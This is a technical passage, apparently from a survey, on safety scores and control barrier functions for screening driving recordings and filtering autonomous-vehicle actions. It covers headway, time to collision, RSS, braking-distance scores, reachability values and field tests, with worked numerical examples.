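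The four parameters are assumptions about people and machines. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that setting B very high makes the rule safer but extremely defensive. An infinite B treats every vehicle ahead as standing still, as the braking-distance score does. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) lists events that break the assumptions, such as sudden ice, fading brakes and a lead vehicle that stops abnormally fast after hitting a boulder.

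None of these scores uses the ego vehicle's current acceleration, so two drivers with the same gap and speeds receive the same score even if one is speeding up and the other is slowing down. Laughter's measure does use it and assumes the follower keeps its current acceleration during the reaction time. The omission matters less in a residual if the score includes speed.

### Scoring one scene

In this example, an ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a lead vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. The table gives each score in metres and its residual, with γ = 0.1, if both vehicles hold their speeds for the next 0.1 seconds.

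| Score | Assumptions | h now | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper distance | 5 m margin | +25.0 | +2.00 |
| Time headway | 1.5 s plus 5 m | −12.5 | −1.75 |
| Time to collision | 4 s required, no margin | +10.0 | +0.50 |
| Braking distance | ego braking 8 m/s² | −9.1 | −1.41 |
| RSS, cautious | response 1 s, acceleration 2 m/s², ego braking 4 m/s², lead braking 8 m/s² | −62.1 | −6.71 |
| RSS, lenient | response 0.5 s, no acceleration, both brake at 8 m/s² | +3.4 | −0.16 |

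The time to collision is 6 seconds, well above the required 4 seconds, which is the longest of the three published thresholds that Laughter uses. But the driver is 12.5 metres too close under the headway score.

The two RSS rows use the same formula and differ by 65 metres. The cautious setting requires a gap of 92.1 metres. Raising the ego vehicle's braking from 4 to 8 m/s² cuts this to 46.6 metres, then halving the response time cuts it to 30.0, and ruling out acceleration during the response cuts it to 26.6. Hasuo's example values, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and ego braking of 4 m/s², require 64.5 metres. Most of the difference therefore comes from how hard the ego driver is expected to brake. Braking at 4 m/s² is comfortable, so a negative score under the cautious setting means that the driver may need to brake harder than that, though a crash may still be avoidable.

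In the lenient row, the driver is 3.4 metres inside the safe set, but the step fails because the score drops by half a metre, about 15%, in a tenth of a second. Under the cautious setting, even full braking at 8 m/s² would fail this step by about half a metre, so a failure there can't be used to judge the driver's choice in that frame.

One way to use both settings is to score the gap by where it falls between them. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025), a study of driver training, used a score from 0 to 1 that compares the gap with a safe distance and an unsafe one to identify tailgating without imminent danger. But such a score stays constant outside that range, so its residual is the same whether or not a very short gap is still shrinking.

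Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for human drivers, robotic cars and wet or icy roads. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) shows that a situation can be safe when a car plans its own path and dangerous when a remote server plans it, because communication lengthens the response time. At 25 m/s, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds at least 2.5 metres to the required gap. For training data, the response time and brakes of the vehicle that will run the policy seem more relevant than the recorded driver's, since the policy will copy the gap but not the driver's reflexes.

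### The road edge and the shape of the car

Road-boundary clearance measures how far the vehicle is from the edge of the drivable area. Digital maps usually store that edge as a polyline, a chain of straight segments. Xu and colleagues, in their road-boundary filter, cover the car with n equal circles and define a score for each circle and each edge:

h = (distance from the circle's centre to the edge) − r, with r = √((L/2n)² + (W/2)²),

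where L and W are the car's length and width. The formula gives the smallest radius at which the circles cover the whole rectangle when they are evenly spaced along the car's axis.

The smallest circle that covers a car 4.8 metres long and 1.9 metres wide has a radius of 2.58 metres. If the car is centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, its true clearance to each edge is 0.80 metres, but the clearance computed with one circle is −0.83 metres, and with three circles it is 0.51 metres. A filter that used one circle would therefore treat ordinary lane keeping as a violation.

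Clearance ignores speed and heading, so a car driving parallel to a kerb scores the same as one steering into it from the same distance until the next frame. If an engineer measures clearance to the lane marking instead of the road edge, a car making a normal lane change can fail. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, its clearance drops from 0.80 to 0.70 metres in a tenth of a second, which fails with γ = 0.1.

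The simplest score for two vehicles uses the distance between their centres. Ku and Lyu (2026) reject it as too conservative at intersections and in narrow lanes. *PC-Diffuser*, their safety layer for a learned planner, represents each car as a capsule, the set of points within half a car's width of its lengthwise axis. The table compares the resulting clearances for two cars of the size above.

| Shape | Side by side, centres 3.5 m apart | In line, bumpers 5 m apart |
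|---|---|---|
| One circle per car | −1.66 m | 4.64 m |
| Three circles per car | 1.02 m | 4.12 m |
| Capsule | 1.60 m | 3.10 m |
| Exact rectangle | 1.60 m | 5.00 m |

The capsule is exact for cars travelling side by side but adds half a car's width beyond each bumper, so it understates the gap between two queued cars by 1.9 metres. Controllers use such approximations partly because they need a score with a smooth derivative. *Optimization-free Smooth Control Barrier Function for Polygonal Collision Avoidance* (2025) constructs such a score for exact polygons, but this takes considerable mathematical work. A data filter only subtracts recorded scores and takes no derivatives, so it can use the ordinary distance between two rectangles.

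### Combining several road users

A real scene contains many vehicles, and the usual way to combine them is to take the lowest score:

h = min(h₁, h₂, …, h_N).

The minimum has a kink where the most critical vehicle changes. Controllers often smooth this out with the soft minimum, which *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) writes as

softmin(h₁, …, h_N) = −(1/β)·ln(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_N)).

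The smoothed minimum never exceeds the true minimum and lies at most (ln N)/β below it. The error is largest when all the scores are equal. With 20 road users and β = 2 per metre, it can reach 1.5 metres. A larger β reduces the error but, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, brings back the abrupt switching that smoothing was meant to remove. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) gives an example in which too small a β gives the wrong result about whether a robot's position is safe. Since a data filter needs no derivatives, the plain minimum is usually the better choice.

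Even the plain minimum of the vehicles' scores can miss a dangerous approach. Suppose vehicle A's score stays at 5 while vehicle B's falls from 20 to 10 in one step. The minimum stays at 5, so the step passes, although vehicle B's own residual is −8 with γ = 0.1. Testing each vehicle separately catches this, along with every step that would fail the test on the minimum. If every vehicle's residual is zero or more, each next score is at least (1 − γ) times that vehicle's current score, and therefore at least (1 − γ) times the current minimum, so the residual of the minimum is also zero or more. Separate residuals also show which road user was involved.

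Taking the minimum score causes a different problem when a vehicle first appears. If the lowest score in one frame is 40 and a newly detected car has a score of 6, the combined score drops to 6 and the residual is −30, whatever the driver did. When that car leaves the scene, the score jumps back up, which can hide a real failure elsewhere. A sudden drop can also reflect real danger, as in a case that *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* describes, where the lead vehicle swerves away and reveals a much slower one close ahead.

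The same jump occurs in robots with limited sensors. *Correct-by-Construction Navigation Functions with Application to Sensor Based Robot Navigation* (2021) uses a safety function that is smooth in the robot's position but jumps in time whenever the robot discovers an obstacle. *Safety With Limited Range Sensing Constraints For Fixed Wing Aircraft* (2020) shows that limited sensing range can also invalidate the safety guarantee, because an aircraft may detect another one too late. For a driving log, the practical remedy is to compute a residual only for vehicles present in both frames and to record each new vehicle's first score separately. A negative first score is worth reviewing, even though there is no earlier score to compare it with.

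A car that cuts in from the next lane is usually in the log already, so its score need not jump. RSS also defines a lateral safe distance, based on how far two vehicles could drift towards each other before they stop moving sideways. Dehler and colleagues explain that RSS considers a pair dangerous only if both the lengthwise and the lateral distance are too short. In terms of scores, this is

h_pair = max(h_lengthwise, h_lateral).

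*Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) takes the maximum of the scores where one condition is enough and the minimum where all must hold. While the other car stays in its lane, the lateral score is positive, which is enough to make the pair safe. As the car moves out of its lane, that score shrinks over many frames. Half a metre matters much more sideways than lengthwise, so it helps to divide each score by a typical value before combining them. It helps to scale road clearance too, because it would otherwise be the lowest score in almost every scene.

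An engineer must also decide which road users to include. Ku and Lyu check whether predicted paths come close and leave out harmless road users, such as parked cars and oncoming traffic in a separate lane. In 68 simulated scenarios where the unmodified planner had crashed, including every vehicle lowered their planner's overall driving score from 0.59 to 0.47 and did not reduce collisions. A data filter can make the same selection from the recorded paths. RSS makes the rear driver responsible for the gap, so a filter that follows it would not fail the ego driver for being tailgated.

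Crossing traffic needs separate treatment. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* describes time to collision as much less valid at intersections, and Dehler and colleagues note that RSS distances there have to follow the vehicles' paths to the point where they cross. Post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving the shared area and the next entering it, can be measured from recordings without any prediction. However, it yields one number per encounter, so it can flag a near miss without showing which step caused it.

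### Comparing scores as training rewards

*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) compared three of these ideas, though as rewards for reinforcement learning and not as data filters. Simulated model cars, with a wheelbase of 16 cm and a top speed of 1 m/s, shared their positions and speeds by radio and learned to cross a four-way intersection. The training runs differed only in the safety part of the reward, which penalised violations of the CBF inequality, short distances, or short times to collision. The time-to-collision version kept the distance penalty for road edges.

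Filter activation measures how much a CBF safety filter would have corrected a trained policy's actions. In these tests, the vehicles carried out the uncorrected actions. For the best policy of each type, filter activation was 1.3% with the CBF reward, 10.0% with the distance reward and 1.9% with the time-to-collision reward. This measure favours the CBF reward, because that policy had trained on the same inequality. A separate score added a point for each completed crossing, subtracted one for each collision and penalised uncomfortable driving. The best policies scored 8.5 with the CBF reward, 4.5 with the distance reward and 7.7 with the time-to-collision reward.

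With good settings, time to collision came close to the control barrier function (CBF) reward. The rewards differed more in how much tuning they needed. Averaged over all the settings tested, the CBF reward scored 7.2, time to collision scored −2.3, and distance scored −2.8.

In this experiment, the barrier function h was itself a distance between circles covering the cars. The CBF reward's advantage over the distance reward thus came from applying the inequality, which accounts for the vehicles' motion, and not from a better underlying score. This gives some support to testing residuals instead of setting a threshold on raw distance. It provides little evidence about which score to use for screening, since the study graded no recorded driving and included neither headway nor RSS. Screening also differs from shaping a policy with a reward over many trials, because each example is kept or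 rejected in a single decision.

### Right of way, signals and hidden road users

A driver who runs a red light at an empty junction passes every score above because no one else is nearby. A driver who forces another to give way may also pass, since the other driver's braking keeps the gap open. RSS has a separate rule for such cases, "right of way is given, not taken". Geometry alone cannot establish who had right of way. The nuPlan benchmark also scores driving direction and speed-limit compliance separately from collisions and time to collision.

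An engineer can express some traffic rules as geometry. For example, they can treat a red light as a stationary obstacle at the stop line and apply the braking-distance score to it. This requires reliable signal labels, which the Waymo dataset lacks for most of its traffic-signal states. Priority at an unmarked junction is harder to express, because it depends on who arrived first and on local law.

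The score also omits hidden road users. If a driver passes a row of parked vans at 15 m/s, a child standing between two of them has no track in the log and does not affect the score. RSS requires caution where visibility is limited, which in practice means assuming that someone could emerge. A filter could do the same by placing an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of the sensors' field of view, but that field of view would have to be recorded, and a log of only vehicle tracks does not include it.

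## What a heuristic score leaves out that a certified barrier function supplies

An engineer can compute the residual with any of these scores, whether or not the score is a valid control barrier function (CBF). *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) calls an unproven function a candidate CBF and warns that authors sometimes skip proving that the candidate is valid. Its first theorem, that a system is safe if a controller exists that keeps it safe, is deliberately empty. A safety guarantee is equally empty if it assumes, without proof, that an acceptable action always exists.

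### What validity requires

Let x be the state of the scene, u the ego vehicle's action, w whatever the other road users do during the step, and f the model that gives the next state. Let U contain the actions the vehicle can physically take, and let W contain the behaviour one assumes of others. The score h is valid for a decay rate γ if

for every x with h(x) ≥ 0, there is a u in U such that h(f(x, u, w)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x) for every w in W.

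The driver has to choose u before knowing w, so one action must work for every w in W. The definition also ties validity to a particular vehicle and road. A score that is valid for a car that can brake at 8 m/s² may be invalid for a loaded van. *SafeSpace* (2026) defines a CBF only for a given set of permitted inputs. Without input limits, any smooth score is a CBF as long as the action always affects its rate of change, as Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) note in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. Most of the difficulty in finding a valid score comes from the limits on braking and steering.

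The inequality alone is not enough, because a constant score of h = 1 never falls and so satisfies it everywhere, even during a crash. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) therefore also requires that every state with a nonnegative score be safe. A single state where no available action satisfies the inequality is enough to disprove a barrier function's validity.

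A log can't prove that a score is a valid barrier function, because it covers only some states and records only one action u and one outcome w at each. A driver half a second behind a lorry may pass every step because the lorry never brakes, so the log doesn't test the score against the braking that W should allow. Careful drivers also rarely enter the states where a fault in the score would show. A failing step disproves validity only if every other available action would also have failed.

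Scenes with several road users add a requirement. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) proves that the minimum of two valid scores is valid if, at every state, a single action satisfies both conditions. A driver between a braking car and a tailgating lorry may be able to satisfy either condition alone but have no action that satisfies both.

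### A stationary obstacle at 30 m/s

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s. It can brake at up to b = 8 m/s², the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, and γ = 0.1. The score is h = d − 5, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and 5 metres is the margin. At full braking, the car needs 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 metres to stop.

If the driver does not brake, the gap shrinks by 3 metres per step and the residual is 0.1·h − 3. The table shows some of the steps from 60 metres onwards, with the result of braking fully from the start of each.

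| Gap at start of step | Score | Residual without braking | Result of full braking from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 55 | +2.5 | stops 3.75 m short of the obstacle |
| 57 m | 52 | +2.2 | stops 0.75 m short |
| 54 m | 49 | +1.9 | hits it at 6 m/s |
| 45 m | 40 | +1.0 | hits it at 13 m/s |
| 36 m | 31 | +0.1 | hits it at 18 m/s |
| 33 m | 28 | −0.2 | hits it at 19 m/s |

The first step to fail comes at 33 metres, almost 0.8 seconds after the last chance to stop. Seven of the steps that pass begin when a collision is already unavoidable.

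In the step at 33 metres, full braking raises the residual only from −0.2 to −0.16, so no available braking satisfies the condition. The score there is +28, which puts the state well inside the supposed safe set, so this one state is enough to show that the score is not a valid CBF.

### Why changing γ does not repair the score

At constant speed v, the score falls by vΔt in each step. The step passes if h − vΔt ≥ (1 − γ)·h, which simplifies to

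h ≥ vΔt/γ.

With these numbers, the requirement is one metre of score for every metre per second of speed. The distance test has become a one-second headway rule with a 5-metre margin. Stopping at the margin requires h ≥ v²/(2b), which grows with the square of the speed. Apart from a standstill, the two requirements agree only at

v = 2bΔt/γ,

which is 16 m/s here. Above that speed the test is too lax, and below it the test is too strict.

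A smaller γ raises the crossover speed. Setting γ to about 0.053 moves it to 30 m/s, with the results in the last column.

| Speed | Score needed to stop at the margin | Score needed to pass, γ = 0.1 | Score needed to pass, γ = 0.053 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.6 m | 5 m | 9.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 10 m | 18.8 m |
| 16 m/s | 16 m | 16 m | 30 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 30 m | 56.3 m |
| 40 m/s | 100 m | 40 m | 75 m |

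The smaller γ catches the late approach at 30 m/s, but at 5 m/s it requires six times the distance needed to stop. With the margin included, a driver approaching the back of a queue at that speed would have to start braking more than 14 metres away.

Besides passing a driver who coasts towards a crash at 30 m/s, the test also fails good emergency braking. Suppose a driver at 16 m/s has a score of exactly 16 metres, with γ = 0.1, and brakes fully. The car stops at the 5-metre margin after 20 steps, but it passes the test only on the first step and fails on the other 19. It fails because its remaining distance shrinks with the square of its speed, while the distance the test requires shrinks only in proportion to speed.

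*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) explains why a different γ can't make the score valid. A different decay function, or another smooth score with the same safe set, can help only if that set is controlled invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some sequence of permitted actions keeps the system inside. The set d ≥ 5 is not controlled invariant because it includes a car 5 metres from the obstacle at 30 m/s. With the brakes and the dynamics fixed, the only remedy is a different set. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) makes the same distinction by calling the states a designer allows the "constraint set" and warning that a vehicle with limited brakes may be unable to stay in it.

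### Subtracting the braking distance

Subtracting the braking distance from the score changes the set:

h = d − 5 − v²/(2b).

During a step of full braking, the car travels vΔt − ½bΔt² and its braking distance shrinks by the same amount, so the score does not change. A nonnegative score that does not fall satisfies the condition for any permitted γ, so full braking is acceptable at every state in the safe set. This proves that the score is valid for a stationary obstacle and a car that can always brake at b.

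In the example, the driver at 60 metres now has a score of −1.25, because stopping at the margin takes 61.25 metres. A driver who coasts in from further away fails every step that starts with a gap below 91.25 metres, which the car reaches about a second before the last chance to stop at the margin. The emergency stop from 16 m/s passes all 20 steps. The choice of γ still affects when a driver must start braking, but it no longer affects whether an acceptable action exists.

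The proof covers only the assumed motion and does not automatically carry over to other models. Under the simpler position update described earlier, where the car keeps its old speed for the whole step, full braking lowers the score by 4 centimetres per step. This error is tiny, but it makes the score invalid at the edge of the set.

Ames and colleagues encountered a larger version of this problem in adaptive cruise control. Their first score required a headway of 1.8 seconds, and they proved it valid for a car with unlimited wheel force. In simulation, the controller exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They replaced the score with two barrier functions that account for the limits of both vehicles. One of these gives the largest safe set those limits allow if rolling resistance is ignored.

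### Looking ahead until every vehicle has stopped

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, November 2026) tested how much this matters in dense traffic. It developed a runtime filter for vehicles that share their positions, speeds and routes by radio. At each step, the filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked fully along its route until it stopped. The new score B is the smallest clearance during this manoeuvre, and the filter applies the discrete-time condition to B.

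If B is nonnegative, the vehicles can always satisfy the condition by starting the manoeuvre. After one step, they are on the same predicted paths with less of each path remaining, so the smallest remaining clearance can't be lower than before. This extends the argument behind the braking-distance score to many rectangular vehicles on curved roads. If the filter has an acceptable action now and the vehicles take it, there will be another at the next step, a property the paper calls recursive feasibility.

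The experiment used ten driving policies that the researchers had deliberately left unsafe. The policies drove simulated full-size cars on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, with 60 one-minute runs per filter. Xu and colleagues also ran ablations, replacing one part of the filter at a time, which let them separate the effect of the look-ahead from that of the vehicle's shape. The collision figures include contact with lane boundaries.

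| Vehicle shape | How far the condition looks ahead | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 1.39 | 60 of 60 |
| Exact rectangle | one step | 0.61 | 60 of 60 |
| Capsule | until all vehicles stop | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| Exact rectangle | until all vehicles stop | 0 | 0 of 60 |

Cars still collided when the filter used their exact rectangular shape but checked only one step ahead. There were no collisions when it approximated each car as a capsule and checked far enough ahead. Four other one-step filters, using various shapes, had between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per kilometre. Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step at which the optimisation had no solution. The capsule led to more frequent emergency braking, with 6.9 fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle-steps against 3.3 for the exact rectangle. An engineer improving a data filter should therefore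 account for stopping distance before refining the outlines of the cars.

The decay rate also mattered little once the score was valid. The full filter avoided all collisions at rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and only the lowest rate reduced the flow of traffic. Another filter, which looked ahead over a fixed period, had no collisions but lost its guarantee in 14 of the 60 runs, so avoiding every collision in these tests did not prove that a filter's score was valid.

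The study also qualifies the earlier result that rewards based on the CBF inequality worked better than those based on time to collision. Xu and Alrifaee obtained that result with model cars limited to 1 m/s. With full-size cars, policies trained on a one-step CBF reward had 0.71 collisions per kilometre on the map they trained on, against 0.86 for policies trained on time to collision. On the other map, the one-step CBF policies did worse, with 1.61 against 1.27. Policies trained on the reward computed by looking ahead until all vehicles stopped had 0.05 on the training map and 0.59 on the other.

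One possible reason is that the one-step reward can accept driving that leaves a car too little room to stop. The reward used a decay rate of 0.2 and steps of 0.1 seconds, and the cars could brake at 6 m/s². With these values, the crossover formula gives a crossover speed of 6 m/s for a stationary obstacle, while the speed limit was almost 14 m/s. At the speed limit, a car needs 16 metres to stop, but the one-step condition accepts constant speed until the clearance falls to 7 metres.

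### A barrier function in live traffic

Simulation leaves out the errors of a real car's sensors and brakes. In *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?*, Gunter, Nice and colleagues (2025) collected 1.17 hours of car-following data in congested freeway traffic from a car with a CBF runtime filter. The filter's score measured the time gap to the vehicle ahead.

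The car did not strictly maintain forward invariance, because after starting in the safe set it later fell short of the required gap by up to 3.4 metres. Of these violations, 90% were under 2 metres. Other drivers also put the car outside the set by merging in front of it. In those cases, when the shortfall exceeded 5 metres, the car was returning towards the set more than 98% of the time. Its smallest gap was 11.7 metres, so it stayed far from a collision. The team suspects that the car braked less than the filter commanded.

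In an earlier test for *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, Gunter, Nice and colleagues recorded 1.9 hours of driving in a Toyota RAV4 around Nashville. To protect a two-second gap, the filter limited the accelerations proposed by a cruise controller that ignored the vehicle ahead. Of 106 car-following episodes, 55 began with the gap too short, for example after a cut-in, and the filter restored it every time. In the remaining driving, the gap still fell as low as 1.17 seconds, and the largest shortfall was 8.7 metres. The team attributes these shortfalls to errors and delays in the sensors and actuators, and to disturbances such as slopes.

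These violations do not contradict the invariance theorem, because its assumptions did not hold. The earlier test used the score h = d − 2v with κ = 0.1 per second, which is not valid for a car with limited brakes. If the gap is exactly two seconds and the car is closing at 20 m/s, the inequality demands braking at 10 m/s². Moreover, the theorem assumes that the car carries out the commanded braking. If it always brakes 0.1 m/s² less than commanded, the score obeys

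ḣ = −0.1·h − 2 × 0.1

when the filter is active, and settles at −2 metres. Such a small error is enough to produce a violation of the size seen in the tests, although this does not establish that it was the cause.

The two tests together cover about three hours of driving. Even near-crashes are rare in ordinary driving, so three hours without a collision is little evidence about crash rates. The tests are more informative about small violations, which were common even with a filter designed to prevent them. A slightly negative score in a planner's log is therefore weak evidence that the planner chose badly.

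### The case for a rough score

A runtime filter with an invalid score may find no acceptable action when the car needs one. A data filter only chooses which demonstrations to keep. If its score is wrong, it keeps a bad demonstration or discards a good one, but no vehicle steers or brakes on the result. A heuristic that improves the data on balance can therefore be worth using even if it would be unacceptable as the only safeguard in a moving car.

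Heuristic scores also need less data. A distance score needs only positions, while a certified score may need each vehicle's braking limits, the road's grip and the routes of everyone nearby. Many recordings lack some of this information, so an engineer who insisted on a certificate might have to discard most of an archive or leave it unscreened.

This argument is weaker when the errors are systematic. The distance test in the example passes late approaches at high speed and fails slow driving and emergency stops, so filtering with it would shift the data towards the behaviour that the engineer wanted to remove. The direction of this bias is clear before any training, though only an experiment could show whether a trained policy would drive worse. The braking-distance score removes the bias, but it also requires measuring the speed and assuming a braking limit.

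A certificate also makes a failing step easier to interpret. If the score is valid and the step starts in the safe set, either the driver had an acceptable action and did not take it, or something happened that the assumptions exclude. With a heuristic score, it is also possible that no action could have passed. Even then, the failure need not mean danger. *On the Degree of Safety* gives an example in which no action satisfies the inequality for a while, yet the system stays in its safe set.

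An engineer can look for states with no acceptable action without attempting a proof. For the distance score, simulating one step of full braking from a grid of speeds and distances would reveal such states. Passing this test would not certify a score, since the grid leaves gaps between its points and the simulation may be wrong, but the test would show where failing steps are likely to be false alarms.

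### When a certificate's assumptions fail

A certified score can fail as badly as a heuristic one if the road has less grip than assumed. With b = 8 m/s², the braking-distance score is zero for a car travelling at 30 m/s, 61.25 metres from the obstacle, so full braking should stop the car with 5 metres to spare. If the road allows only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 20 m/s, slightly faster than in the earlier example, where the distance test raised its first alarm at 33 metres.

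*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* explains why a single braking figure is hard to defend. Available braking falls on downhill slopes and in curves, where turning uses some of the tyres' grip, and it also varies with tread depth and brake wear. The paper calculates that the required following distance at 25 m/s, with a half-second response time, ranges from 1.4 metres when the follower brakes far better than the lead vehicle to 727 metres when the follower is on ice and the lead has excellent grip. A certificate for the worst case would reject almost all normal driving.

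The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving safety separately in each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has identified the right region. The same approach could work for an archive, with a different braking limit for each combination of weather and road. However, if a log records rain but not grip, the engineer still has to guess the limit.

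Some violations of the assumptions cause only small errors. Xu and colleagues proved in 2015 that, for a valid barrier function, a small enough disturbance leads to a limited violation. They simulated a car that had to keep a 1.8-second headway, without giving its controller the slope of the road. The slope changed the car's acceleration by up to a tenth of gravity. With κ = 5, the theory limited the shortfall to 0.353 metres, and the simulated car stayed within that limit. A result like this helps on gentle hills but not on ice, where the brakes can't deliver the force that the condition requires.

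Other drivers can violate the guarantee's assumptions in a single step. The guarantee covers only a system that starts in the safe set, and Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2025) point out that another driver's unsafe merge can put the vehicle outside it. Widening W to include such merges preserves the guarantee but shrinks the safe set, sometimes so much that it excludes ordinary traffic. The filter for connected vehicles avoids the problem by assuming that all vehicles cooperate and communicate without delay. Human drivers do neither, so the filter's certificate does not extend to recordings of them.

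A certificate also covers only what its score measures. In their last experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles on the roundabout with simulated ones under their filter. No vehicle collided over 115 kilometres, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mostly because vehicles entered the roundabout sooner. Human drivers had an even chance of pulling out in front of a circulating vehicle that was 3.89 seconds away, while the filtered policies had an even chance at 1.39 seconds. In one case, the circulating vehicle had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s, but the filter certified the entry as safe because it has no rule for right of way.

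## Learning or computing a better barrier function

Subtracting the braking distance gave a valid score for one car and one stationary obstacle, but few hazards have such a simple formula. For other scenes, an engineer can compute a score from the manoeuvres still available to the driver, which requires a vehicle model and assumptions about other road users. The engineer can instead train a neural network on recordings to produce the score. This requires less modelling, but most published methods assume that the demonstrations are safe.

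### Simulating an escape manoeuvre

Let ℓ(x) be a simple measurement that is negative in a failure, such as the clearance to the nearest vehicle minus a margin. A backup policy is a fixed escape rule, for example "brake fully in the current lane until stationary". Starting from a recorded frame x, a program simulates the backup policy π and takes the lowest measurement along the way:

B_π(x) = min{ℓ(x₀), ℓ(x₁), ℓ(x₂), …}, with x₀ = x.

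This score can't fall while the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre, as with the look-ahead filter for connected vehicles. The backup action therefore satisfies the discrete-time condition for every permitted γ whenever B_π is zero or more. This holds for any backup policy, though a poor one gives a small safe set.

The program repeats the simulation for each behaviour other road users might show and keeps the lowest result. In car-following, the worst case is usually a lead vehicle that brakes hard while the follower reacts late. Because the simulation checks every moment of the manoeuvre, it also handles the case where the ego vehicle brakes harder than the lead, which the RSS formula misses.

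Basing the score on one manoeuvre can be too strict. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 50 metres from a stationary obstacle, can't stop in time, and with a 5-metre margin its braking score is −11.25. But a driver who steers with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² moves 2.5 metres across in about 1.1 seconds and 34 metres of road, and can miss the obstacle if the next lane is free. Simulating both manoeuvres and taking the higher score avoids this problem. The result is still valid because the driver can continue with whichever manoeuvre scored higher. Each manoeuvre must end in a state that stays safe, such as a standstill off the carriageway. Otherwise, the simulation will stop before the danger has passed.

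### The reachability value function

Reachability analysis considers every available action instead of a short list of manoeuvres. If f(x, u) is the state that follows from taking action u in state x, the value function satisfies

B(x) = min{ℓ(x), max_u B(f(x, u))}.

B(x) is the lowest value that the measurement ℓ will reach if the vehicle starts at x and acts as well as possible from then on. The standard method divides the state space into a grid, sets B = ℓ everywhere, and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

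The equation shows that B is a valid discrete-time CBF. B is never greater than ℓ, so every state with B ≥ 0 is free of failure. B(x) is never greater than the highest value of B that any action can reach in one step, so some action u gives B(f(x, u)) ≥ B(x). If B(x) ≥ 0, that action satisfies the CBF condition for any γ. To include other road users, one replaces the highest reachable value with the highest value that the driver can guarantee against all the assumed behaviours of those users.

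For the stationary obstacle with ℓ = d − 5, the best action is full braking, and ℓ is lowest when the car stops. The value function is therefore d − 5 − v²/(2b), the same braking-distance score as before.

Most scenes have no such exact solution, and grids quickly become too large. A grid for two cars in one lane, with 100 steps for the gap and 40 for each speed, has 160,000 cells. A third car with its own gap and speed raises the number to 640 million. A library of simulated manoeuvres avoids this growth because it starts only from states that occur in the log.

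### Grading the action as well as the state

A small change gives a score for a state and an action together:

Q(x, u) = min{ℓ(x), B(f(x, u))}.

The table applies it to the car travelling at 30 m/s, with frames 0.1 seconds apart, maximum braking of 8 m/s² and γ = 0.1.

| Gap | B(x) | Lowest passing score | Q if coasting | Q if braking at 4 m/s² | Q if braking fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 8.75 | 7.88 | 5.75 | 7.26 | 8.75 |
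| 50 m | −11.25 | −10.13 | −14.25 | −12.74 | −11.25 |

Inside the safe set, Q(x, u) ≥ (1 − γ)·B(x) holds exactly when the residual is nonnegative. At 70 metres, only near-maximum braking passes.

At 50 metres every option fails, including the emergency stop. The difference B(x) − Q(x, u) is more informative here, because it measures how far the driver's action fell short of the best available one. It is zero for full braking and 3 metres for coasting. A filter using this difference would keep the emergency stop as an example and flag the coasting.

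Once a network has learned Q, it can score a recorded state and action without a dynamics model or the next frame. It can also learn Q from recorded transitions, using min{ℓ(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′)} as the target, where x′ is the recorded next state. The maximum is a problem because it includes actions that nobody took in the recordings. The network has to extrapolate their values, and taking the maximum favours the largest overestimates.

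### Learning values from recorded outcomes

Tayal and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the maximum and using only the recorded action. For a single recording, their equation then gives a score equal to the lowest measurement in the rest of the clip. This score can't fall from one frame to the next, so only clips with a negative measurement can fail the test. For screening, the score adds almost nothing to a search for negative measurements.

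A network trained on many drivers instead learns the typical outcome from each state. The method shifts this estimate towards the better outcomes with expectile regression, which penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If two equally common outcomes leave 10 metres and 0 metres, ordinary regression gives 5 metres, while expectile regression with the weight τ set to 0.9 gives 9 metres. A step fails when its result is clearly worse than what the better drivers in the archive achieved from a similar state, which is a reasonable way to grade driving.

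But a good outcome may be due to luck. Suppose drivers often approach a stationary queue too fast. Half the time the queue moves off and the lowest measurement is +4; otherwise it is −6. The average is −1, but the expectile with τ = 0.9 is +3, so the network learns a safe value for the fast approach. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that chance disturbances can produce over-optimistic values and that they did not train the method for worst-case disturbances.

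The training target needs one more correction, because a network that gives every state the same very low score also satisfies the equation. The paper therefore mixes in some of the raw measurement:

(1 − λ)·ℓ(x) + λ·min{ℓ(x), B(x′)}, with λ close to 1.

The mixed score is never lower than the exact one, so any error makes a state look safer than it is. With λ = 0.95, a state with 20 metres of clearance and a next score of −1 receives +0.05.

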